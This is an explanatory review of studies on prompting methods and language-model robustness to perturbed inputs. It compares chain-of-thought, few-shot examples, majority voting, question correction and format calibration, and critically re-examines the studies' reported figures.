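Chain-of-thought prompting corrected about 2.3 of Claude's errors for each one it introduced. Over 83,870 questions, only the chain-of-thought answer was right in 3,413 cases (4.1%), and only the direct answer was right in 1,454 (1.7%). Romanou and colleagues describe these results as error rates of 1.7% with reasoning and 4% without, but their appendix shows that the figures count disagreements between the two methods. Error rates that low also wouldn't fit Claude's accuracies of about 90%.

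This is a net gain of 2.3 points. The accuracies in the table give gains of only 1.0 point on clean questions and 1.4 points on perturbed ones, so the two analyses must have used different questions or weighted them differently.

The evidence that reasoning adds robustness looks weaker when comparing error rates instead of accuracy. Reasoning lowered the error rate from 8.0% to 7.0% on clean questions and from 10.8% to 9.4% on perturbed ones, a relative reduction of about 13% in both cases. Perturbation increased errors by about a third with either method. The simplest explanation is that reasoning made Claude slightly more accurate overall without making it more robust to perturbations.

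The grading could also have affected such a small difference. When a program couldn't extract an answer to a question, the team excluded that question for both methods. This meant both methods were scored on the same questions, but it could hide harm if perturbations often made answers impossible to extract. In the main Brittlebench tests, the same three perturbations lowered Claude's accuracy by 4.3 to 6.5 points, from 78.6%. The reasoning experiment found higher accuracies and smaller drops, which the exclusions may partly explain. Another possible reason is that the team averaged over questions instead of benchmarks, which would give more weight to MMLU, the largest benchmark.

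The team also examined whether perturbations made the reasoning worse. GPT-5 graded each chain of thought from 0 to 100 for logic, completeness, clarity and how well it justified the answer. The average score was 89.2 for clean questions, and perturbations lowered it by 2.15 points according to the appendix's table, or 2.61 according to its text. Each additional point was associated with a 1.1-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. Multiplying the drop in score by 1.1 gives an expected accuracy loss of 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points, close to the measured loss of 2.38.

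Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the perturbation leaves the reasoning intact. That is plausible, but the link between reasoning quality and accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. The judge grading the reasoning was given the correct answer and told to ignore whether the model had reached it. If the judge still gave lower grades to reasoning that led to a different answer, quality and accuracy would be correlated even if poor reasoning hadn't caused the errors.

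### In programming, the kind of perturbation matters

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, compared chain-of-thought and direct prompting on 210 difficult Python problems from the MHPP benchmark and 298 more practical tasks from BigCodeBench. The model wrote a plan in pseudocode before the program under chain-of-thought prompting, and only the program under direct prompting. The team perturbed each task's description but left the required function's name and inputs unchanged, so the same automatic tests could check every program.

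The study covers six models but compares robustness for only two, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The team dropped two CodeLlama models because planning consistently made them worse. On MHPP, for example, the larger one solved 17.1% of problems directly and 8.1% with a plan. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also did worse with a plan, but the team excluded them partly because they don't provide the token probabilities needed for other parts of the study. The results therefore provide little evidence about the robustness of models that planning harms even on unaltered tasks.

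The study's measure, relative degradation, is the performance drop rate under another name. The table gives its average size for each perturbation.

| Change to the description | Example | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | "iNpUt" | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | "fucntion" | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | "numver" | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Added synonyms | "sort and arrange" | 12.5% | 8.0% |
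| Substituted synonyms | "locate" for "find" | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| Changed word endings | "returned" for "returns" | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Round-trip translation | whole description reworded | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(The study prints the chain-of-thought figure for substituted synonyms as 8028, but its place in the ranking fits 8.0%.)

Chain-of-thought prompting had a smaller figure than direct prompting for synonyms and translation, but a larger one for damaged spelling, random capitals and changed word endings. The averages over all seven perturbations were close, at 12.7% for direct prompting and 13.4% for chain-of-thought prompting. Liu and colleagues suggest that replacing key words harms direct prompting more because it relies on them, while the written plan in chain-of-thought prompting depends more on the description's grammar and structure.

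The figures are too noisy to establish this explanation. They are averages of absolute values, so gains count the same as losses and random variation doesn't cancel out. That variation could matter a lot because some of the original scores were very low. DeepSeek-Coder solved 7.4% of the BigCodeBench tasks (22 of 298) on its first direct attempt at the lower temperature, so solving three more or three fewer would count as a 14% change. Without repeated runs of the unchanged prompts, it is hard to know whether a change as slight as "returns" to "returned" disrupted the plans more than misspelled words did.

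Warning the model that the description might contain typos or paraphrases made both methods more stable, and it helped direct prompting more consistently. The warning also changed which method scored higher on clean problems. Without it, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 26.2% of the MHPP problems directly and 27.6% with a plan. With it, the model solved 32.4% directly and 31.0% with a plan. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from compensating for an unclear instruction.

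### How the written reasoning changed

Liu and colleagues also looked at how perturbations changed the path from plan to program, and identified three patterns:

- **Lengthening:** the model adds redundant or circular steps and starts the program later. Substituted synonyms and round-trip translation typically triggered this at a high temperature, and it tended to turn successes into failures.
- **Branching:** the model moves between incompatible interpretations of the task, then mixes them in the program. Swapped and replaced letters typically triggered this at a high temperature. It was the most harmful pattern.
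- **Simplification:** the model shortens its plan and commits to a solution early. Added and substituted synonyms typically triggered this at a low temperature. It helped when the early interpretation was right and hurt when it was wrong.

Irregular capitals in a problem description can change a model's plan, as happened with Qwen2.5-Coder on a scheduling problem. Each task had a start time and a duration, and the program had to choose the shortest available task first. Given the original description, the model planned to put all the tasks in a queue ordered by duration. Given the version with irregular capitals, it planned to keep track of the current time and choose only from tasks whose start time had arrived.

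Neither printed program appears to solve the problem. The first ignores the start times, and the second never removes finished tasks from its list, so it would run forever. In this case, the perturbation changed the reasoning but did not turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

The type of pattern is also only weakly associated with whether the program passed, at 0.094 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Whether a chain became longer or shorter is therefore a poor predictor of whether its answer is right.

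### Noisy tools and reasoning models

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tasks that require tools, such as searching for facts or handling customers' requests. It added user noise, such as vague, contradictory or irrelevant instructions, and tool noise, such as failed calls and incomplete or misleading results. Many of these changes are much larger than a typo, and a contradictory instruction changes the meaning of a request.

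The team reports that reasoning models were less robust than other models in most scenarios. They propose that reasoning models often treat noise as important information and build a plausible explanation around it. For example, if a search tool returned a wrong date, a model might construct a sequence of events to fit it. They attribute this to training on carefully cleaned data, which gives models little practice at ignoring bad information. They base this explanation on the models' reasoning traces and didn't test it by training similar models on clean and noisy data.

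The scores in the study's main table suggest a different conclusion. The first two columns below, calculated from those scores, show the average share of the clean score that each group lost. Seven models appear both with and without reasoning, and the last column shows how many of them lost a smaller share with reasoning on. The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, and VitaBench covers services such as deliveries.

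| Tasks and noise | Other models | Reasoning models | Same model lost less with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, tool noise | 38% | 31% | 5 of 7 |
| Customer service, user noise | 13% | 10% | 3 of 7 |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 26% | 21% | 4 of 7 |
| VitaBench, user noise | 21% | 17% | 3 of 7 |
| Search, tool noise | 18% | 22% | 4 of 7 |

Reasoning models lost a larger share only on the search tasks. The team based its conclusion on results split into narrower scenarios, such as airline and retail tasks, so the conclusion appears to depend on how the results are averaged.

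Comparing reasoning models with other models gives weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in training, size and skill with tools, any of which could affect how well they handle a failed search. The reasoning group includes o3 and GPT-5.2, while the other group includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off removes most of these differences. In those comparisons, reasoning reduced the relative loss in 19 of 35 cases, increased it in 15, and made no difference in one. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

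The choice of noise could also have favoured one group. The team refined the instructions for generating noise to do as much damage as possible to o3, which is a reasoning model. This might make the noise especially harmful to similar models, although o3 lost a smaller share of its score to tool noise on the customer-service tasks than any other model in the table.

### When the direct answer contains reasoning

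The difference between the two methods has become harder to measure because many recent models reason even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Researchers found that chain-of-thought prompts generally gave ordinary models a small gain in average accuracy. The gain was smaller for models that already reasoned by default, and reasoning models gained little or nothing while taking considerably longer to reply.

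In the same tests, chain-of-thought prompting could make answers more variable, and it sometimes caused errors on questions that a model otherwise got right. This random variation can look like sensitivity to wording when the tester runs each prompt variant only once.

Asking for only the answer doesn't reliably prevent reasoning either. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For the "requested" baseline, they asked for the final answer without any working. For the "forced" baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens, leaving almost no room to reason.

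When asked for only the answer, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions from GSM8K and MATH-500. An LLM judge found reasoning steps in about two thirds of these long answers and in at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, accuracy was 17.7% when the team forced an immediate answer and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Many supposedly direct answers were therefore closer in accuracy to chain-of-thought answers than to forced answers.

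The effect was large even for Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. When asked for only an answer to 398 problems from MATH-500, it gave a long reply 79% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for only an answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing the model to give only an answer.

Ariel and colleagues measured gains in accuracy, not robustness to damaged questions, but their results matter for robustness tests because rewording an instruction can change how often a model reasons. They tested six wordings of the request for a final answer on GSM8K. The models wrote long answers to every question when given no instruction about working, and they still showed working a third of the time when told not to under any circumstances. Among models whose share of long answers varied substantially between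 four of the wordings, accuracy always rose with that share. Forced answers averaged between 22.8% and 25.1% accuracy under all six wordings.

A perturbed instruction could therefore lower accuracy by making a model reason less often. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reasons and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the original instruction leads it to reason on half the questions, its accuracy is 55%. If a rewording reduces that share to 20%, its accuracy falls to 40%, even though neither way of answering has become less accurate. Testers can check for this by recording the length of each reply. A sudden fall in the share of long replies would suggest that the model is reasoning less often. Length is a less reliable sign when the final answers are themselves long, such as the names in HotpotQA.

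Robustness tests that asked for a direct answer without limiting the reply may therefore have compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Testers who can write the start of the model's reply can avoid this by forcing an answer, but doing so can also cut off a correct answer or make the model behave unusually. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Testers can compare lower and higher reasoning settings for these models on the same perturbed questions, but the lower setting doesn't show how the model would do without reasoning.

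## How do few-shot examples, voting and other prompting methods compare?

Few-shot examples don't reliably make a model more robust, and voting can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. Repairing a damaged question before the model answers it, or combining answers from several prompt formats, has helped more consistently. However, these methods have been tested on few models, and the perturbations mostly differ from test to test.

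### Few-shot examples

Romanou and colleagues ran Brittlebench's multiple-choice tests on six open-weight models, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful word-level change and the most harmful padding.

| Model | Word-level, no examples | Word-level, with examples | Padding, no examples | Padding, with examples |
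|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 8.8 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.1 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 22.5 |

Few-shot examples reduced the accuracy loss for some models and increased it for others. If we also count paraphrases and added material such as personas, the worst drop was larger with examples in 15 of 24 cases and smaller in 8. The examples also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions for five of the six models.

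The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B's accuracy, which fell from 76.7% to 49.4% when the model received examples and five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. With the same padding and examples, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below the roughly 25% that guessing would achieve, most likely because many of its replies contained no answer the grading program could find. Such replies may also explain part of losses like Qwen3-8B's.

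The ranking of the six models was nevertheless more stable with examples. The rank correlation between the clean and perturbed orderings, averaged over 15 perturbations, was 0.90 with examples and 0.82 without. Examples increased the correlation for every perturbation except padding with spaces. The ranking can stay stable despite larger performance drops if every model loses about the same amount. Examples may therefore help a tester who only wants to know which model is best, even if they make the individual models less robust.

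### What perturbed examples teach

If the questions will contain perturbations, a tester can put similar ones in the examples. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Llama 2 models. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo eight solved problems from GSM8K, followed by a perturbed question. Perturbing all eight examples instead of none raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average when the perturbation was a synonym, a repeated sentence or an added intermediate result. It didn't help with typos, and Zheng and Saparov suggest this is because the model had already seen plenty of them in training.

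The same study used clean examples to compare zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, chain-of-thought prompting with one example, and least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into simpler subproblems. On GSM8K, synonyms lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 points, depending on the method, and typos lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4 points. The kind of perturbation mattered much more than the method. Zheng and Saparov conclude that the zero-shot method was more robust, but the differences between methods are too small to give this much support. The synonyms were also crude because the software ignored context, producing sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day".

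Perturbed examples had a less desirable effect on fact-checking. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models a claim containing a number, along with evidence, and asked whether the claim was true. Some changes to the numbers kept a true claim true, such as replacing "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent", while others made it false, such as giving a range that excluded the real figure. The models received no examples, two ordinary examples (one true claim and one false), or a set of perturbed examples in which the change had made every claim false. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, gave the right verdict.

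| Edit to a true claim | No examples | Two ordinary examples | Perturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range that keeps the claim true | 62.2% | 67.0% | 44.4% |
| Range that makes the claim false | 80.3% | 72.9% | 89.4% |

Aarnes and Setty report that prompts without examples did better than prompts with two, and that perturbed examples helped in most cases. Both findings concern edits that made a claim false, where a good model should change its answer. Edits that kept the claim true are the ones that test robustness, and on those the results largely reverse. Across 11 models and settings, two ordinary examples cut the average accuracy drop from 8.0 to 4.3 points for rounded numbers and from 13.6 to 8.7 points for ranges. These drops are approximate because the unaltered set contains more claims than the edited sets. Perturbed examples, which the study tried on only two models with reasoning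 on and off, gave lower accuracy than no examples in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The perturbed examples seem to have made the models stricter about every numerical difference. Without examples, a model treated a claim of $330,000 as close enough to evidence of $300,000, but it rejected the claim after seeing the perturbed examples. In Zheng and Saparov's study, by contrast, the perturbed examples kept their correct solutions, so they showed oddly worded problems being solved as usual. Perturbed examples can therefore teach a model either to ignore a change or to react to it.

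### Correcting the question before answering it

A model can also try to repair the question first. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, propose a method of this kind, called RoP. It relies on Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an earlier technique that shows a model pairs of inputs and outputs and asks it to write an instruction connecting them. RoP has four steps:

1. GPT-4o perturbs some training questions, which gives pairs of damaged and original questions.
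2. APE turns these pairs into a correction instruction, such as one to fix spelling errors while preserving the meaning.
3. A model follows this instruction to rewrite each test question.
4. APE writes a second instruction from corrected questions and their answers, and the model uses it to answer the rewritten test question.

The team compared RoP with plain prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, APE alone, and PromptAgent, which improves an instruction over many rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions from six arithmetic datasets. Plain prompting averaged 84.3% on the clean questions. The table gives average accuracy on the perturbed ones.

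| Perturbation | Plain | Chain-of-thought | APE | PromptAgent | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 77.5% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Lookalike characters ("tîmês") | 76.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Homophones ("bee" for "be") | 72.2% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 58.9% | 58.4% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 74.0% |

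RoP had the highest average in every row, but its lead over chain-of-thought prompting was only 0.3 to 2.7 points except on irrelevant sentences. RoP used a different correction instruction for each kind of perturbation, and the one for irrelevant sentences told the model to remove "extraneous details". In real use, a system might not know in advance what is wrong with a question. It would then need a more general instruction, which might work less well.

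The figures also don't separate robustness from accuracy. Mu and colleagues measure every method's loss against plain prompting's accuracy on clean questions, rather than the method's own accuracy on them. On one dataset, chain-of-thought prompting scored 96.3% on misspelled questions, while plain prompting scored 90.5% on clean ones. By this measure, the misspellings improved chain-of-thought prompting's performance, but the method was probably just better at the arithmetic.

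The team tested three levels of severity by changing 1, 4 or 7 characters per question. RoP was more accurate than plain prompting at every level, and its accuracy fell less steeply as the number of changes rose. The study plots the accuracies but doesn't list them, so it is hard to judge how much RoP's advantage grew.

### How much comes from the correction alone?

Mu and colleagues also tested parts of RoP separately on three of the datasets. The averages below follow from their results.

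| Method | Misspellings | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Correct and answer in a single reply | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Second instruction only | 71.9% | 70.5% |
| Correction only | 76.5% | 73.2% |
| Both (RoP) | 77.4% | 76.6% |

Correction alone accounts for 83% of RoP's gain on misspellings and 56% of its gain on homophones. The second instruction did little without correction. After correction, it added 0.9 points on misspellings, which is well within what chance could produce on datasets of this size. It added 3.3 points on homophones, which is more likely to be a real effect but comes from single runs.

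Asking the model to correct the question and answer it in the same reply worked no better overall than plain prompting. Separating the two tasks seems to help, perhaps because the model then answers an already corrected question instead of one it has to reinterpret while calculating.

An ordinary dictionary-based spellchecker, which needs less computation, also improved accuracy in five of six tests, although RoP did better in all six. The spellchecker lowered accuracy only on misspelled algebra problems, from 89.2% to 86.4%. Mu and colleagues attribute this drop to the spellchecker not using context, which can lead it to replace an important word with the wrong one.

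The gains were much smaller for newer models. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, RoP improved on plain prompting by 5 to 18 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average gain for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini was 1 to 4 points, because those models lost less accuracy to begin with. RoP also used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens per question as plain prompting. A vote over two or three plain answers would use about as many tokens as RoP, but the study didn't include one.

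Automatically generated instructions can also introduce problems. One of the APE instructions in the study told the model to "create math word problems", when its task was to solve them. More generally, most prompt optimizers look for the instruction with the highest accuracy without checking whether paraphrases of it also work. *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) proposes searching for an instruction whose close paraphrases also perform well.

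### Methods for reducing sensitivity to format

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison and looks at formatting. It tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using formats that differed in details such as capital letters, separators and option labels. The main measure was the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

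The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples, and the team compared four robustness methods with it:

- **Batch calibration** corrects a model's general preference for one answer.
- **Template ensembles** average the answer probabilities over several formats.
- **Sensitivity-aware decoding** penalizes answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the input change.
- **Consistency training** fine-tunes the model to give similar outputs for differently formatted versions of a prompt.

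A second baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on differently formatted prompts, shows whether consistency training adds anything.

Batch calibration was the most successful at reducing sensitivity. Compared with few-shot prompting, it significantly reduced the range for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. For each possible answer y to question x, it calculates

score(y) = log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x) over a batch of questions

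Suppose that with one prompt format, a model typically assigns a probability of 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". If it assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" on a particular question, calibration selects "no", because 0.3 is unusually high for "no" and 0.7 is slightly low for "yes". A format change that shifts every question towards "yes" therefore has little effect on the calibrated answers.

This correction backfires when most of the answers really are "yes". When the team altered the datasets so that 90% of the items had the same correct answer, batch calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the few-shot baseline. A tester who uses it needs to know roughly how common each answer should be.

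Template ensembles significantly reduced the range for four of the eight models but lowered average accuracy, because one bad format could pull down the average probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy considerably, but it reduced the range for only one model and increased it for another. Consistency training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both accuracy and range for every model. Sensitivity-aware decoding had the worst average rank for prediction quality among the five methods compared.

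The grading method also affected these results. Seleznyov and colleagues normally took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. When the models instead wrote their answers and a program looked for an exact match, accuracy varied more between formats for all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, the typical standard deviation rose from 1.5 to 16 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* found the opposite, that scoring by probability exaggerated sensitivity. The findings may differ because Seleznyov and colleagues' examples showed the models what form of reply to use. That would make the option probabilities informative, while exact matching would still reject correct answers written in another form.

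For commercial services that don't return probabilities, the team replaced averaging with a majority vote over formats. On ten of the tasks, voting reduced the average range from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1. The range fell in 19 of 20 cases, and accuracy stayed almost the same. A bad format does less harm in a vote because it contributes only one wrong answer, however confident the model is in it.

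### What a vote averages out

Self-consistency also takes a vote, but over several answers to the same prompt. It averages out randomness in the model's word choices, so it needs a temperature above 0. It can't average out the effect of the prompt's wording, because every answer uses the same wording.

Voting over samples can even make the wording matter more. In this invented example with two possible answers, a model does well with two wordings of a question and badly with a third.

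| Accuracy | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Majority of five answers | 99% | 99% | 6% |

The gap between the best and worst wordings grows from 70 points to 93. A vote over three answers, one from each wording, is right 85% of the time, no matter which wording the user typed. It averages out some of the effect of wording and some of the randomness. The vote fails if most wordings are bad. If wording 2 also had 20% accuracy, the vote would be right only 33% of the time.

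Voting over several instruction templates does not remove a typo in the question, so the model may misread it the same way in every vote. To avoid this, the question has to change between votes, but if a model misreads the typo when rewording the question, the new version would still contain the error.

### When voting lowers accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives five independent votes, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three votes are:

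P(majority right) = 10p<sup>3</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + 5p<sup>4</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>5</sup>

For p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.84. For p = 0.4, they add up to 0.32. For single answers at p = 0.4, the chance that two repeated results agree is 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.52.

| | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if each vote is right 70% of the time | 70% | 84% |
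| Agreement between repeated results | 58% | 73% |
| Accuracy if each vote is right 40% of the time | 40% | 32% |
| Agreement between repeated results | 52% | 57% |

Voting makes the results more stable in both cases, but in the second it does so by choosing the wrong answer more often. An output-based score would improve in both cases.

Maloyan proves a similar point about committees of models. If more than half of the members give the same answer, and none of those members changes it under any permitted perturbation, the committee's answer can't change either. This guarantees stability but not accuracy, since the shared answer may be wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that a larger committee is more accurate if its members are independent and each is right more than half the time.

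With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are all different. The book also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only when the right answer is the most common one.

Reasoning may weaken this advantage. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with unlimited possible answers, models with reasoning on produced only 43% to 65% as many different answers as with it off. Agreement between samples is therefore weaker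 evidence of correctness for a reasoning model. Giving more weight to confident answers did not significantly outperform a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset.

### Voting on perturbed inputs

Few studies seem to test self-consistency directly under perturbation. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) does so with a task in which models check the steps of mathematical solutions. On perturbed inputs, majority voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.3% to 32.0% on one measure and from 54.1% to 31.1% on another. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning had similar drops on the first measure. The paper attributes the drops to voting reinforcing a model's mistake when the model consistently applies the wrong rule.

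That explanation can't fully account for the largest drop if the scores are accuracies and the votes are sampled the same way as the single answers. A large vote fails only on questions where a single answer is correct at most half the time. If a model's average accuracy is 76.3%, no more than about 47% of the questions can be of this kind, so its accuracy with voting should be at least 53%. Something else, such as different sampling settings or a problem in reading the replies, probably contributed.

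Voting helped more after training. A version of Qwen3-14B that was fine-tuned for the task and used voting scored 81.7% at locating errors in perturbed solutions, the study's best result on that measure. This fits the five-vote example, in which voting helps only if the model is already right more than half the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems, where they are least likely to be right that often.

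There is less evidence about the robustness of tree-search prompting, in which a model explores several partial solutions and continues with the most promising. Zheng and Saparov describe one such method, tree-of-thought prompting, but don't test it, and neither Mu and colleagues nor Seleznyov and colleagues include it in their comparisons. Results for self-consistency can't show how robust tree search is, because a typo could affect both the partial solutions and the model's judgment of which to keep.

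### The results side by side

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different models, questions and perturbations. The last column shows whether each result is a fair comparison within its own study.

| Comparison | Study | Perturbations | Metric | Result | Fair within the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot against zero-shot | Romanou and colleagues | word-level changes, padding, added material, paraphrases | worst accuracy drop | larger with examples in 15 of 24 cases | yes, but single runs |
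| Two examples against none | Aarnes and Setty | rounded numbers and ranges | accuracy drop | smaller with examples in 17 of 22 cases | partly: clean and perturbed sets differ |
| Perturbed against clean examples | Zheng and Saparov | synonyms, repetition, intermediate results | accuracy on perturbed questions | 3.5 points higher (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K) | yes |
| RoP against plain prompting | Mu and colleagues | five kinds, from misspellings to irrelevant sentences | accuracy on perturbed questions | 2 to 15 points higher | for accuracy only: robustness needs RoP's own clean score |
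| Batch calibration against few-shot | Seleznyov and colleagues | prompt format | best-to-worst range | smaller for 6 of 8 models | yes, if answers are balanced |
| Template ensembles against few-shot | Seleznyov and colleagues | prompt format | best-to-worst range | smaller for 4 of 8 models | yes |
| Vote over formats against few-shot | Seleznyov and colleagues | prompt format | best-to-worst range | smaller in 19 of 20 cases | yes, but not with the two rows above: other models, fewer tasks |
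| Vote over samples against one answer | *Beyond the Answer Key* | perturbed solutions to check | score on perturbed inputs | 76.3% to 32.0% (GPT-OSS 20B) | doubtful: voting alone can't explain the drop |
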